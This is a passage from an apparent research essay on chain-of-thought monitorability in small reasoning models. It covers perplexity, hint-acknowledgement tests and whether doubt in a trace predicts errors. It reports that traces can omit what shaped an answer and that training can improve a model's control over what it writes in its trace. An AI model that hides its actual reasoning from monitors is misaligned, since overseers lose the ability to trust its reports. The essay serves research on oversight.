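Small models might need their traces more because they can do less work internally before each token. OpenAI research supports part of this idea. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report that models reason better without a written trace when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. They also report that some architecture changes improve reasoning without a trace. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) likewise reports a strong correlation between perplexity and what models can do without a trace.

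Small models generally predict text less well than large ones trained on similar data. If the pattern extends to small models, there should be more problems that they can solve only by writing out the steps. Boppana and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B commits to an answer later than larger models do, which also suggests this.

The data from Ballon and colleagues give only weak support to the idea that smaller models depend more on their traces. Without a trace, Qwen3-4B lost more of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro than Qwen3-14B did (42% versus 34%), as expected. But gpt-oss-120b, the largest model, also lost 42%. Larger models can do more without a trace, but they also use traces to solve problems that small models fail with or without one. Differences in training between Qwen3 and gpt-oss may also matter.

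Whether a model relies on its written reasoning probably depends more on how hard the question is for it than on its number of parameters. Even the 124-million-parameter model without traces solved most short problems. Anthropic acknowledges that the questions in its hint tests may have been too easy to require a trace, and models might have to reveal more of their actual reasoning on harder ones. A small model reaches that point on easier questions than a large one does.

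Even when a model needs its trace to reach an answer, the trace can leave out something that influenced that answer. In *Lie to Me*, the two small models were less likely than average to acknowledge the hint. Longer traces may not solve this, because small models often write them when they are stuck, although OpenAI found that monitoring a model through its trace works better when the model reasons for longer.

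OpenAI researchers, who reported the perplexity finding, also report that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its trace. Most small reasoning models are trained on model-generated data, so they may learn to write their traces in a particular style even if they depend on them to solve hard problems.

### What unfaithfulness means for doubt

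Doubt can predict errors even in an unfaithful trace, because the prediction depends only on how often hedged answers turn out to be wrong.

Because the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer, it is risky to take the doubt in it literally. If a model writes "maybe I'm misreading the pack size" and gets the answer wrong, the pack size may have had nothing to do with the mistake. The model might have followed a hint, remembered a similar problem or made an error in a step it never questioned. Even if the doubt doesn't describe an existing problem, it can still affect what the model does next, as the experiments with inserted doubt showed.

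Researchers measured the link between doubt and errors on ordinary benchmark questions, where most mistakes come from the difficulty of the problem. That link may not hold when the prompt contains a wrong hint, because the trace may then contain a fluent argument for the hinted answer with no sign of doubt. Length might still give some warning, since Anthropic found that traces were longer when they didn't mention the hint, but that result comes from two large models. To find out whether doubt gives any warning in small models, researchers could compare the number of doubt markers in traces that reach the same wrong answer with and without a hint.
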